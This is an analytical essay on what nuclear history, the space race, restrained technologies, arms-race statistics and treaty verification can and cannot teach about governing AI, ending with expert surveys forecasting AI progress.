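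Grace concluded that Joliot's paper on the number of neutrons led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. She also thought that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone, although Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Weart lists discoveries that physicists withheld, including one that may have had this effect. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor, but did not publish. German physicists relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about why they gave up on carbon, so the decision not to publish is only a possible cause.

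A case study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis is harsher on Szilard and his colleagues, arguing that they failed to influence the decisions about the bomb. Langosco (2022), reviewing it in *Linkpost*, distinguished a weaker claim, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they work with well, from a stronger one, that only the decision-maker can reliably affect a decision. Langosco accepted the weaker claim but was not fully convinced of the stronger one. The events of 1939 fit the weaker claim well, since Szilard got most journals and laboratories to agree even though he wasn't the decision-maker at any of them. Weart thinks the French might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them.

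### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

Once the US Army ran the bomb project, it could enforce the secrecy that Szilard had only been able to request. General Leslie Groves, who headed the Manhattan Project, divided the work into compartments so that few people knew more than their own task required. The effects of this compartmentalization are an important part of *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a study of nuclear diplomacy that Dafoe wrote with the historian Waqar Zaidi.

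The secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from learning a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the British team, passed information from the project to Moscow. Groves also released information himself when he supported publication of the Smyth Report in August 1945. He wanted to justify the project's cost and mark out what people could safely discuss, and he believed the report would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. They also compared the first and second editions and noticed that Groves had cut a reference to an unforeseen problem in the Hanford reactors.

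American officials were badly informed about their own weapons. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few there were.

Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science policy, had advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe blame secrecy for the bad forecast, because it let Groves win arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew and kept people like Bush and Conant from challenging him openly. But contempt for Soviet industry was common in Washington, and Groves might have made the same mistake without secrecy, though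 there is better evidence that secrecy kept the mistake from being corrected.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe mainly wanted to know whether powerful people would make the right decision when the alternative was catastrophe. They studied the years 1944 to 1951, mostly through the work of other historians, above all Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. They had much less evidence about the Soviet government than about the American one.

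Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and to begin talks before an arms race started, but neither did. In November 1945 Bush drafted a plan under which countries would first share basic science and then admit inspectors, and the United States would finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Stalin agreed that December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

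The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, assumed that inspection alone would not be enough to stop countries building bombs. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the uranium and do all the dangerous work. The Authority's plants would be spread among countries so that no single state would gain too much if the scheme collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the planners hoped would be hard to make into a bomb. Other scientists soon pointed out that this idea was impractical.

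Truman then made Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, the American delegate to the commission. On 14 June 1946 Baruch presented a tougher version. It removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with swift punishment and began with a survey of Soviet resources. Moscow would have had to reveal its uranium and facilities before the Americans gave up anything, and the Americans could have withdrawn once they had the information. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. The veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

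Ten members of the commission voted in favour on 31 December, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it amazing that the talks got as far as they did. They conclude, with AI in mind, that a frightening new technology can make radical proposals respectable, and that pragmatic officials may support such proposals but will drop them quickly. They also suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office, but they base this on a guess about why Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, made his strongest case for international control just before he retired.

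### Why the plan failed

A case study can test a causal claim without a control group, using a method political scientists call process tracing. The researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what the records should contain if each were true, and then checks the records. Zaidi and Dafoe do not formally run such a test, but they recommend something close to it. Because the whole episode is a single observation, they advise readers to learn more from the decisions made along the way than from the outcome.

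Historians have put forward three main reasons for the failure.

| Explanation | What historians should find if it is right | What they have found |
|---|---|---|
| Stalin would have refused any plan | A bomb programme that started before the American terms and never slowed; private messages that treat the talks as publicity | A crash programme from August 1945; an offer of inspection that followed American criticism |
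| American secrecy destroyed trust | Soviet leaders who knew little about the bomb and changed course when they learned of it | Soviet espionage by 1943; faster work after Hiroshima |
| The terms fixed an American lead | Soviet objections to the stages, and a better response to softer terms | Objections to the stages in *Pravda*; no pause in Soviet bomb work under softer terms |

The best evidence about Stalin comes from cables he exchanged with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October a scientific adviser complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet Union on this point, and suggested adding a call for permanent international inspection.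 Stalin approved two days later, commenting only that inspectors for general disarmament should be separate from those for atomic energy. If he had expected foreign inspectors to come, he would probably have asked where they could go and what they could see.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation. Stalin had spies in the Manhattan Project, so he knew about it despite American silence, although that silence may have offended him. Secrecy probably mattered more in Washington, where Groves's forecast of a long monopoly gave officials little reason to make concessions. That helps explain why the Americans offered so little, but not why Stalin rejected the offer.

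The terms were lopsided, and *Pravda* objected that the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. But the American proposal of December 1945 had been softer, since it let the parties start a new stage before finishing the previous one. Stalin agreed to the commission that month and kept building his bomb. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because no American proposal offered him early disarmament.

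The crash programme is also weaker evidence against Stalin than it looks. Let A be the claim that he would have refused any plan, and B the claim that a fairer plan would have won him over. When a new piece of evidence E turns up,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(E | A) ÷ P(E | B).

Suppose someone starts out thinking A and B are equally likely. If A is true, a crash programme was almost certain, say 95 per cent. If B is true, Stalin might well have started one anyway, as insurance or as something to bargain with, so say 70 per cent. The ratio is about 1.36, so the fact that he started one raises the probability of A only from 50 to 58 per cent.

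Suppose a historian found an order from Stalin to keep building the bomb in secret whatever the Americans signed. Even if A is true, such an order may never have been written down, so say the chance of finding one is 30 per cent. If B is true, say the chance is 2 per cent. Finding the order would then raise the probability of A to 94 per cent. These percentages are invented to illustrate that evidence is strong when the rival explanation makes it unlikely.

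Holloway describes no such order. The closest thing is a remark Gromyko made about forty years later, which Holloway quotes from a book by Gromyko's son. Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The refusal may therefore have depended partly on what Stalin expected the Americans to do.

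Inspections also posed a problem that neither leader had created, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed targets for American bombers. This explanation is hard to separate from the one about Stalin's character, since a less suspicious leader might also have kept inspectors out.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. This is a problem if an effect is defined as the difference between two potential outcomes. Suppose Stalin would have rejected even a fair plan, and Washington would have kept its bombs even if Stalin had been accommodating. Changing either one alone would still lead to failure, so each has an effect of zero, although changing both would make a difference. The alternatives in which Zaidi and Dafoe think control might have succeeded are therefore drastic, such as equal military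 power on both sides, or Stalin dying in autumn 1945 and having more accommodating successors. The archives support their view that a better-drafted plan would probably have failed too, but can't show how likely success was in those alternatives.

### Two races that were partly imagined

The Baruch Plan concerned a real rival, but in two other cases the United States raced hard against an opponent who was hardly competing. Haydn Belfield has written about both cases, asking whether the people who urged the country to sprint were really in a race. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022), he and Christian Ruhl argue that exaggerated fears of an arms race are common, and they apply the warning to talk of an AI race between the United States and China.

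One case is the wartime race for the atomic bomb. German scientists had discovered fission, and Szilard and his fellow refugees saw no reason to think Germany would lose its lead. Roosevelt authorised the Manhattan Project in December 1941. In 1942 the German authorities decided against a comparable project. Historians still argue over whether they scaled back a bomb programme or never really had one.

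The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time. Some researchers think Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs if it had made an all-out effort from about mid-1940. But this fear better explains why the American project started than why it continued. By late 1944 Allied investigators had found German papers indicating that Germany had no bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. If the German threat had been the only motive, work should have slowed, but the Americans tested a bomb in July and used two in August.

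The other case is the "missile gap". In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, using a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. Within weeks the Gaither Report, by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets might soon be far ahead in long-range missiles. American intelligence estimates predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. But Soviet leaders had decided against building their first long-range missile in large numbers. In September 1961, after receiving satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate to between ten and twenty-five launchers, which was still too high. By then the United States had begun a very large missile build-up.

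Belfield and Ruhl call this mistake "suboptimal arming", the political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up poorly suited to a state's actual security situation. They want policymakers to examine claims about a rival's capabilities dispassionately and to remember the biases that make such claims persuasive.

That is sensible advice, but these two cases can't show how often such fears are wrong. They are well known because the fear turned out to be exaggerated. Choosing cases by how they ended is called selection on the outcome, and it leaves out cases that ended differently. For example, Groves was far too relaxed about the Soviet bomb. An official in 1946 who had learned to distrust alarming claims about rivals would have agreed with him.

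### The space race and prestige

All the races discussed so far were about security, or at least the people running them thought so. In *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, the political scientist Barnhart (2022) examines what happens when states compete for prestige. She argues that scholars have focused almost entirely on security, and that prestige races can differ from security races in what states buy, when the races start and which states take part. Her main case is the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union.

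The timing of the Moon programme fits her argument. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961, and an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed the following week. Kennedy then asked his vice-president for a space programme that promised dramatic results and that the United States could win. He announced the goal of a Moon landing on 25 May, and American astronauts achieved it in July 1969. If security had been the main motive, the money should have gone first to missiles and spy satellites. Those programmes did receive a lot, but the Moon programme, which had little military use, cost roughly 0.4 per cent of national income at its peak, about the same share as the Manhattan Project. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviets, and he told the head of NASA in a recorded meeting in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space".

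In her earlier dissertation, Barnhart found that states are more willing to spend on prestige after a public humiliation, and that the dominant state will match a humiliated state's spending if the two are close in influence. Her examples were the Scramble for Africa and the Cold War race for nuclear parity. The space race fits this pattern only loosely, because Sputnik and Gagarin's flight embarrassed the stronger state.

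Whether governments race out of fear or for prestige affects which remedies might work for AI. Two governments that race out of fear might slow down if each could verify what the other was doing. If they race for prestige, verification would not help much, and the one behind might even learn from it how much faster it had to go. A prestige race may also be easier to end, because one side wins it. American spending on the Moon programme was already falling before the first landing.

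### What the cases agree on, and the dispute over secrecy

In all of the nuclear cases, people acted on beliefs about a rival that they could not check and that were often badly wrong. The chances for cooperation were also brief. Szilard had a few weeks in the spring of 1939 before the French published, and American support for international control lasted roughly from autumn 1945 to mid-1946. Both schemes needed nearly everyone to join, and one important refusal was enough to make each fail.

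The studies disagree about secrecy. Grace thinks the secrecy Szilard proposed probably slowed Germany, while Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy damaged American decisions and made cooperation harder. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in who was kept out. Szilard wanted to share results among laboratories in four countries and hide them from the dictatorships, while Groves hid information from his own government. But even Szilard's approach had a drawback, because when each side hides its work, neither can tell when the other has stopped. The Americans went on fearing a German bomb for two years after Germany had decided not to build one.

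Openness also had drawbacks, as the Smyth Report showed. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy because leaders can privately make offers that voters would punish, citing Nixon's approach to China. So governments would draw opposite lessons from the same history depending on whether they wanted to delay a rival or reassure it.

The studies also differ on Szilard. Belfield treats him as a cautionary example, a good man who helped start a race against Germany for the atomic bomb when Germany was not racing. Grace's findings weaken that charge. Szilard and Einstein did alert Roosevelt in 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, but Grace found no evidence that the committee caused the American project to speed up later.

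## How far do lessons from past technologies carry over to AI?

Anyone who draws lessons for AI from the failure of the Baruch Plan must argue both that they know why the plan failed in 1946 and that the same causes would defeat a similar plan now. The second claim is about external validity, and it is unusually hard to test. Researchers normally check whether a finding holds elsewhere by repeating the study there, and nobody can yet do that with an AI treaty.

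If A led to B in the past because certain conditions held, that lesson carries over to AI if those conditions hold again, whatever else has changed. Overall resemblance between AI and the earlier technology therefore matters less than people tend to assume. For example, the fact that nuclear weapons explode and AI systems don't has no bearing on whether secrecy inside a government produces bad forecasts. But it matters a great deal for inspections that uranium is radioactive and computer code isn't, because radiation can help an inspector find a hidden stock.

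Uncertainty compounds when a lesson from history depends on several judgements. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure of having read the history correctly, and 80 per cent sure of each of three conditions that must hold in AI's case for the lesson to carry over. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. If any of them is wrong, the lesson might still be true of AI for some other reason, but the history would not be grounds for believing it.

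Researchers also have to choose which past technology to compare with AI. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that people have compared AI to fire, climate change, the human brain, nuclear fission and first contact with aliens. The choice determines much of the advice. Writers who start from nuclear weapons discuss treaties and deterrence, while those who start from electricity discuss schools and factories. The European Union's AI Act draws on product safety law. No rule determines which comparison is correct, and authors usually already have a view about AI when they pick one.

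### Forty-three works on AI and the bomb

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined nuclear terms, such as "arms control", with "artificial intelligence". Hatz then screened titles, abstracts and introductions, followed up reference lists, and kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain.

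Works comparing AI with nuclear technology fall into four problem areas. Some, including those by Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe, examine the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists and officials first tried to control it. Others are about strategy between rival powers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapt mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from racing to superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage the data centres. A third group is about international institutions, and often about whether AI needs something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Most authors who examine that idea stress its limits. The remaining works draw on the domestic regulation of nuclear power, where operators must show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold and must report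 accidents and near misses.

Early works mostly looked to the 1940s for comparisons with AI, while later ones look more to inspection and arms control treaties. Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy may now change faster than researchers can study it.

Critics of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons say the two technologies are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon that governments developed, while AI is a general-purpose technology that companies develop. Hatz replies that most authors are not trying to copy nuclear policy. They use the comparison to borrow concepts, to learn what to avoid, and to get people to take ambitious proposals seriously. None of these uses requires the technologies to be closely alike.

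Historical precedent is most convincing when it is used to defend ambitious proposals against claims that they are impossible. For example, the events of 1946 disprove the claim that no great power would ever consider giving its most powerful technology to an international body. Because one counterexample is enough to disprove that claim, it hardly matters how similar AI is to the atomic bomb. But precedent is weak support for a proposal, since it shows only that officials might discuss it.

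Concepts borrowed from past technologies can suggest hypotheses about AI. Deterrence between nuclear powers relied on each side being able to strike back after an attack. The AI version relies on a state being able to notice a rival's project in time and disable it. Knowing the nuclear theory leads researchers to ask whether states can do this, but the Cold War provides no evidence about whether they can.

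Hatz's argument does not work for warnings. One warning in the review, from Boudreaux and colleagues, is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead, because the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for that reason. This warning combines a claim about why Stalin rejected the plan, which historians dispute, with a prediction that governments today would react in the same way. It therefore requires as much similarity between the nuclear case and AI as a positive lesson would. Hatz rightly adds that it is useful to discover that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ. But a researcher must first know what made the policy succeed, because a difference between the technologies matters only if the policy depended on it.

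A comparison used to suggest ideas is not evidence that the ideas will work, and one used as a warning is evidence only to the extent that the causes of the past outcome are also present with AI. The number of authors who find the nuclear analogy useful does not settle whether it is. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations about AI and works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. Both rules could easily have excluded a scholar who concluded that nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI.

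### Starting from electricity

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares AI with the technologies of past industrial revolutions. He argues that a country's rise depends more on how widely it spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy, even if somebody else invented it, than on whether it dominates new industries. The usual view is that countries rise by dominating these industries, which scholars call leading sectors.

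Ding's cases cover three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain had many mechanical and civil engineers, and associations that connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so mechanisation spread widely. In the second, Germany had the star chemists and the leading chemical industry, but the United States moved ahead by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, while American firms used computers in many more kinds of business. Each time, the winner had better ways of training large numbers of ordinary engineers, from night lectures at mechanics' institutes in the first revolution to computer science degrees in the third. Ding also tests the argument statistically on a wider group of countries by comparing their software engineering skills with their use of computers.

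Germany and Japan are valuable cases because the older theory predicts that they would overtake their rivals, and they didn't. A study of winners alone could not have tested that prediction.

But Japan might have failed for other reasons. In a roundtable of reviews with a reply by Ding, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang objects that Japan's population was much too small for its economy to match America's. Ding answers that he is interested in productivity as well as size, and that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its output per person peaked at about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output reached 71 per cent. Even so, with about half the population, Japan would have needed twice America's output per person to match its total output, so its failure to do so is weak evidence against any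 theory. The stall in Japan's productivity is better evidence for Ding, although Kang blames it on complacency and on governments that avoided reform.

Drezner objects that the theory explains the past but gives little help with the future, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding concedes that perfect forecasts are impossible, but points to a method that counts how many classes of patent use a given technology's vocabulary. Drezner also notes that the benefits take decades to arrive, which is longer than most politicians can wait. Ding responds that he was trying to find out how technology changes the balance of power, and that acting on the answer is the politicians' job.

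If Ding is right, much of the talk about an AI race concerns the wrong contest. He thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, but that American policymakers are preoccupied with stopping the newest inventions from leaking. For example, he calls turning away Chinese students self-destructive because they add to America's supply of AI engineers. If a six-month lead in the laboratory makes little difference, there is also less to gain by skipping safety tests to get it. That would reduce the danger only if governments and companies believed it, and the missile gap showed that states can race hard on a false belief. The theory is also about economic power, and a country that adopted AI slowly could still build one system that did great harm.

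### If AI does the research

Ding's lesson relies on at least two conditions. A shortage of trained people must be what limits how fast a technology spreads, and rivals must be able to catch up by copying. With electricity, people had to train electricians and redesign factories, and both took decades. The first condition might not hold for AI that could do the work of engineers and researchers, and the second would not hold if that AI also improved itself faster than rivals could copy it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise this possibility in the roundtable when they ask whether AI is in a class of its own, but Ding's reply does not address it.

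Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, examines when an early lead would last. It models two competing economies and follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. The basic idea fits in one line:

next year's gap = this year's gap × (1 + a − d)

Here a is the rate at which a lead reinforces itself and d is the rate at which the follower catches up. If a is 10 per cent and d is 15 per cent, the gap shrinks by 5 per cent a year and is about 40 per cent smaller after a decade. If a rises to 20 per cent, the gap grows by 5 per cent a year and is about 63 per cent larger after a decade. Sytsma's model has several gaps that affect one another, but in its simulations leads also fade in some cases and compound in others.

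AI that speeds up AI research is one way to get a lasting lead, but Sytsma finds others. Wide use can generate data that improve the system, and profits can pay for more hardware. So Ding could be right that diffusion is important but wrong about how long a lead lasts, because the country that spread AI most widely might become impossible to catch.

The simulations show that this could happen under the model's assumptions, including that AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, but they do not show how likely it is. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth that shoots up towards infinity is harder to reach than recent economic models implied, although growth could still be faster than exponential. The slow spread that Ding describes may also hold back progress if AI researchers have to test their systems in factories, hospitals and offices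 to find out what needs fixing.

### Technologies that people left alone

Wars and races are well documented, but it is harder to find the occasions when people could have gained from a technology and chose not to pursue it. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for such occasions by brainstorming, asking around and reading. It wanted cases in which someone passed up a large gain because of harm that would fall on others. Its list, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases that the group has investigated:

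| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

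The list also names chlorofluorocarbons, airships and human genetic engineering, among others, as plausible cases that nobody there has investigated.

All of these are on the list because somebody held back, which makes the project an example of selection on the outcome. It is tempting to look at the list, notice that most of the technologies faced strong public or professional opposition, and conclude that opposition works. Suppose a researcher finds ten abandoned technologies, eight of which people had opposed. That finding fits both of these imaginary worlds, each with a hundred tempting technologies:

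| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies that faced opposition | 40, of which people abandoned 8 (20%) | 80, of which people abandoned 8 (10%) |
| Technologies that did not | 60, of which people abandoned 2 (3%) | 20, of which people abandoned 2 (10%) |

In World A, opposed technologies are six times as likely to be abandoned as unopposed ones, while in World B opposition makes no difference. The researcher cannot tell the worlds apart without counting the technologies that people went on to develop, which the search leaves out. Even in World A, people went ahead with 32 of the 40 technologies that faced opposition.

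The project can still disprove the claim that people always build whatever is profitable, and the details of each case offer some evidence about how restraint comes about. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several such lessons. A small scientific community can keep a subject off limits, but the taboo may be fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years. Limits on use can also slow development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition from about 1970 reduced the number of new plants and left companies with fewer chances to learn how to cut costs.

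These details matter only if someone was tempted, and AI Impacts is not sure that anyone was. Earlier vaccines would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from them. If nobody could have profited more from earlier vaccines, there was no temptation to resist. AI is different because companies clearly expect to profit from it.

AI Impacts also doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering would work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in AI research. It points out that the feared harm from most past technologies grew with the amount in use, so two nuclear plants were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, limiting AI as successfully as nuclear power has been limited would still not be enough.

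### Comparing treaties, and counting arms races

One way to reduce the problem is to choose cases by a rule that doesn't depend on their outcomes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international arrangements covering technologies with both civilian and military uses. It covers the same four points for each: its purpose, its powers, who governed it, and whether any country had broken it or been suspected of doing so.

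The main conclusion of studies of past technologies is that agreements need verification. The best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention but ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973 to 1991. The outside world learned of it from defectors, the first of whom reached Britain in 1989. By contrast, inspectors can visit chemical plants and nuclear sites, and under the START treaties American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases.

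Some of the agreements had inspectors and others didn't, so comparing them is better than studying a single case. But Wasil and colleagues found an instance of non-compliance under all five, so the outcome they recorded never varied. Inspected countries cheated too. IAEA inspectors confirmed Iran's secret nuclear work only after an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, and Russia protected it at the UN Security Council. Russia itself stopped American inspections in August 2022. There is also a selection problem like the one in the studies of nuclear threats. Governments may accept inspectors mainly where they have little wish to cheat, in which case we would wrongly attribute to inspections restraint that would have happened anyway.

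Studies of arms races have many more cases, and they test whether a race leads to war, which matters for AI. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported a strong link between arming and the escalation of disputes, but critics challenged his index and his choice of disputes. *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* repeated the test with other measures of arms races and other sets of disputes, and found a positive and significant link every time.

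Studies that look only at disputes leave out the arms races that produced none. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) argued in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* that this selection effect had left earlier studies unable to separate races that provoke war from races that deter it. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals in arms races and 100 pairs that are not. Among the racing pairs, 10 have a military dispute and 5 of those disputes become wars. Among the others, 40 have a dispute and 10 become wars. A researcher who studied only the disputes would find that racing doubles the chance of escalation, from 25 to 50 per cent, even though racing halves the chance of war across all the pairs, from 10 to 5 per cent. Gibler and colleagues therefore looked for arms races within rivalries, and listed 71 of them.

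Even that list depends on judgement. Nioutsikos, who reviews statistical work on Greece and Turkey, argues that numbers alone cannot distinguish an arms race from two countries that happen to build up their forces at the same time. Researchers still need case studies to find out why each side was arming.

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, avoid that judgement by measuring spending instead, in 161 countries over 75 years. They find no sign that higher spending raises the risk of conflict in the short run. Ten years after a 12 per cent increase, the risk is lower by about 2 per cent of its average level, mainly because there are fewer civil conflicts. The reduction is 3.6 per cent for democracies, while for autocracies the risk rises by 0.84 per cent. For pairs of countries, they find no significant effect on direct conflict, but they do find a reduction when they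 include indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's enemies. That result rests on only 61 conflicts.

Countries do not set their military budgets at random, so this is not a design-based study. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that the bias should make military spending look more dangerous than it is, because countries spend more when they expect a war. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out other factors that might both raise military budgets and prevent wars.

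Applying either body of work to AI requires two further assumptions. The first is that competition over a general-purpose technology resembles competition over weapons, but Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a label for AI competition as a whole. The second is that findings about war also apply to neglect of safety, which is what many people who worry about an AI race fear. These datasets record wars, and a race could make war less likely while making careless engineering more likely.

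### Can inspections verify restraint?

A single lesson is easier to check than a whole analogy. Nuclear inspectors have sometimes been able to confirm that a country was keeping to its limits, and many proposals for AI assume that inspectors could do the same. The table lists conditions that helped in the nuclear case, with an assessment of whether each holds for advanced chips and for software. Software here includes a trained system's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

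| Condition | Nuclear material | Advanced AI chips | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Few facilities can produce it | Yes, at weapons grade | Yes | No |
| Nobody can copy it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspectors can detect hidden stocks | Partly, by radiation | Partly; no radiation, but large data centres are conspicuous | No |
| Inspectors can tell permitted from forbidden use | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
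| Owners can allow inspection without losing secrets | Partly | Partly | Hardly |

The comparison between chips and uranium holds up fairly well, which is why several works in Hatz's review propose regulating chips the way governments regulate uranium. In one of these, Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods and institutions in advance. In another, Sastry and colleagues accept the logic but note that chips are harder to detect than uranium, and that releasing a trained system's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware to run the system can use it, and counting the chips that trained it can't prevent that.

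One missing condition can be enough to defeat an inspection, so it would be a mistake to add up the rows. For chips, the serious gap is the difficulty of telling permitted use from forbidden use. AI Impacts observes that a data centre training an AI system may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power plant is recognisable early in its construction. The nuclear record therefore gives some support to the claim that inspectors could verify how many chips a country keeps at its declared sites, but much less to the claim that they could verify what the chips are doing, which a treaty on dangerous AI would probably require.

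Chips may also have an advantage over uranium. Wasil and colleagues mention proposals for hardware that would automatically alert an international authority when it detected unauthorised code or unusual network connections. If engineers could make this hardware hard to tamper with, it would help chips meet the condition they now fail. Nuclear inspectors had seals and cameras, but the uranium itself could not send alerts, so their experience provides little evidence about whether governments would trust such a chip or allow a foreign authority to receive its alerts.

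## Can expert forecasts stand in for missing data?

When history has no close parallel to an event, researchers can ask informed people how likely it is. Political scientists have good reason to be wary of the answers. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from people paid to comment or advise on politics and economics. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts. As a group, the experts did worse than crude statistical rules, such as one that assumes recent trends will continue.

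Tetlock found that how experts thought affected their accuracy more than how much they knew. He called those who explained most things with one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who drew on many ideas "foxes". Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities. This is discouraging for the study of AI risk, where most questions are long-range and many experts rely on one big idea.

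Tetlock also helped find ways to improve forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, he and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. A small group, whom they named superforecasters, predicted world events well year after year. Teamwork, careful averaging of forecasts and training in probability also helped. But most of the questions had answers within about a year, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes, which they couldn't do when predicting human extinction.

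### Choosing the experts

The first step in an elicitation is to decide whose judgement to collect. Katja Grace has led a series of surveys of AI researchers since 2016. The organisers write to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, rather than picking experts by reputation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which is the source of the probabilities in Dafoe's research agenda. Dafoe and Baobao Zhang of Yale's political science department were among the co-authors.

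Some survey respondents estimate when high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when machines will be able to do every job. The last column below gives the median probability that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all jobs | Extremely bad outcome |
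|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The date for all tasks hardly moved in six years, then became thirteen years earlier in the survey that followed the launch of ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50 per cent date of 2060 from a separate survey that Zhang and others ran in late 2019. People who had also answered in 2016 gave a later date than before, 2076 instead of 2062, but the group was small and the change could be due to chance. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a further round in 2024 and sums up the respondents' views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

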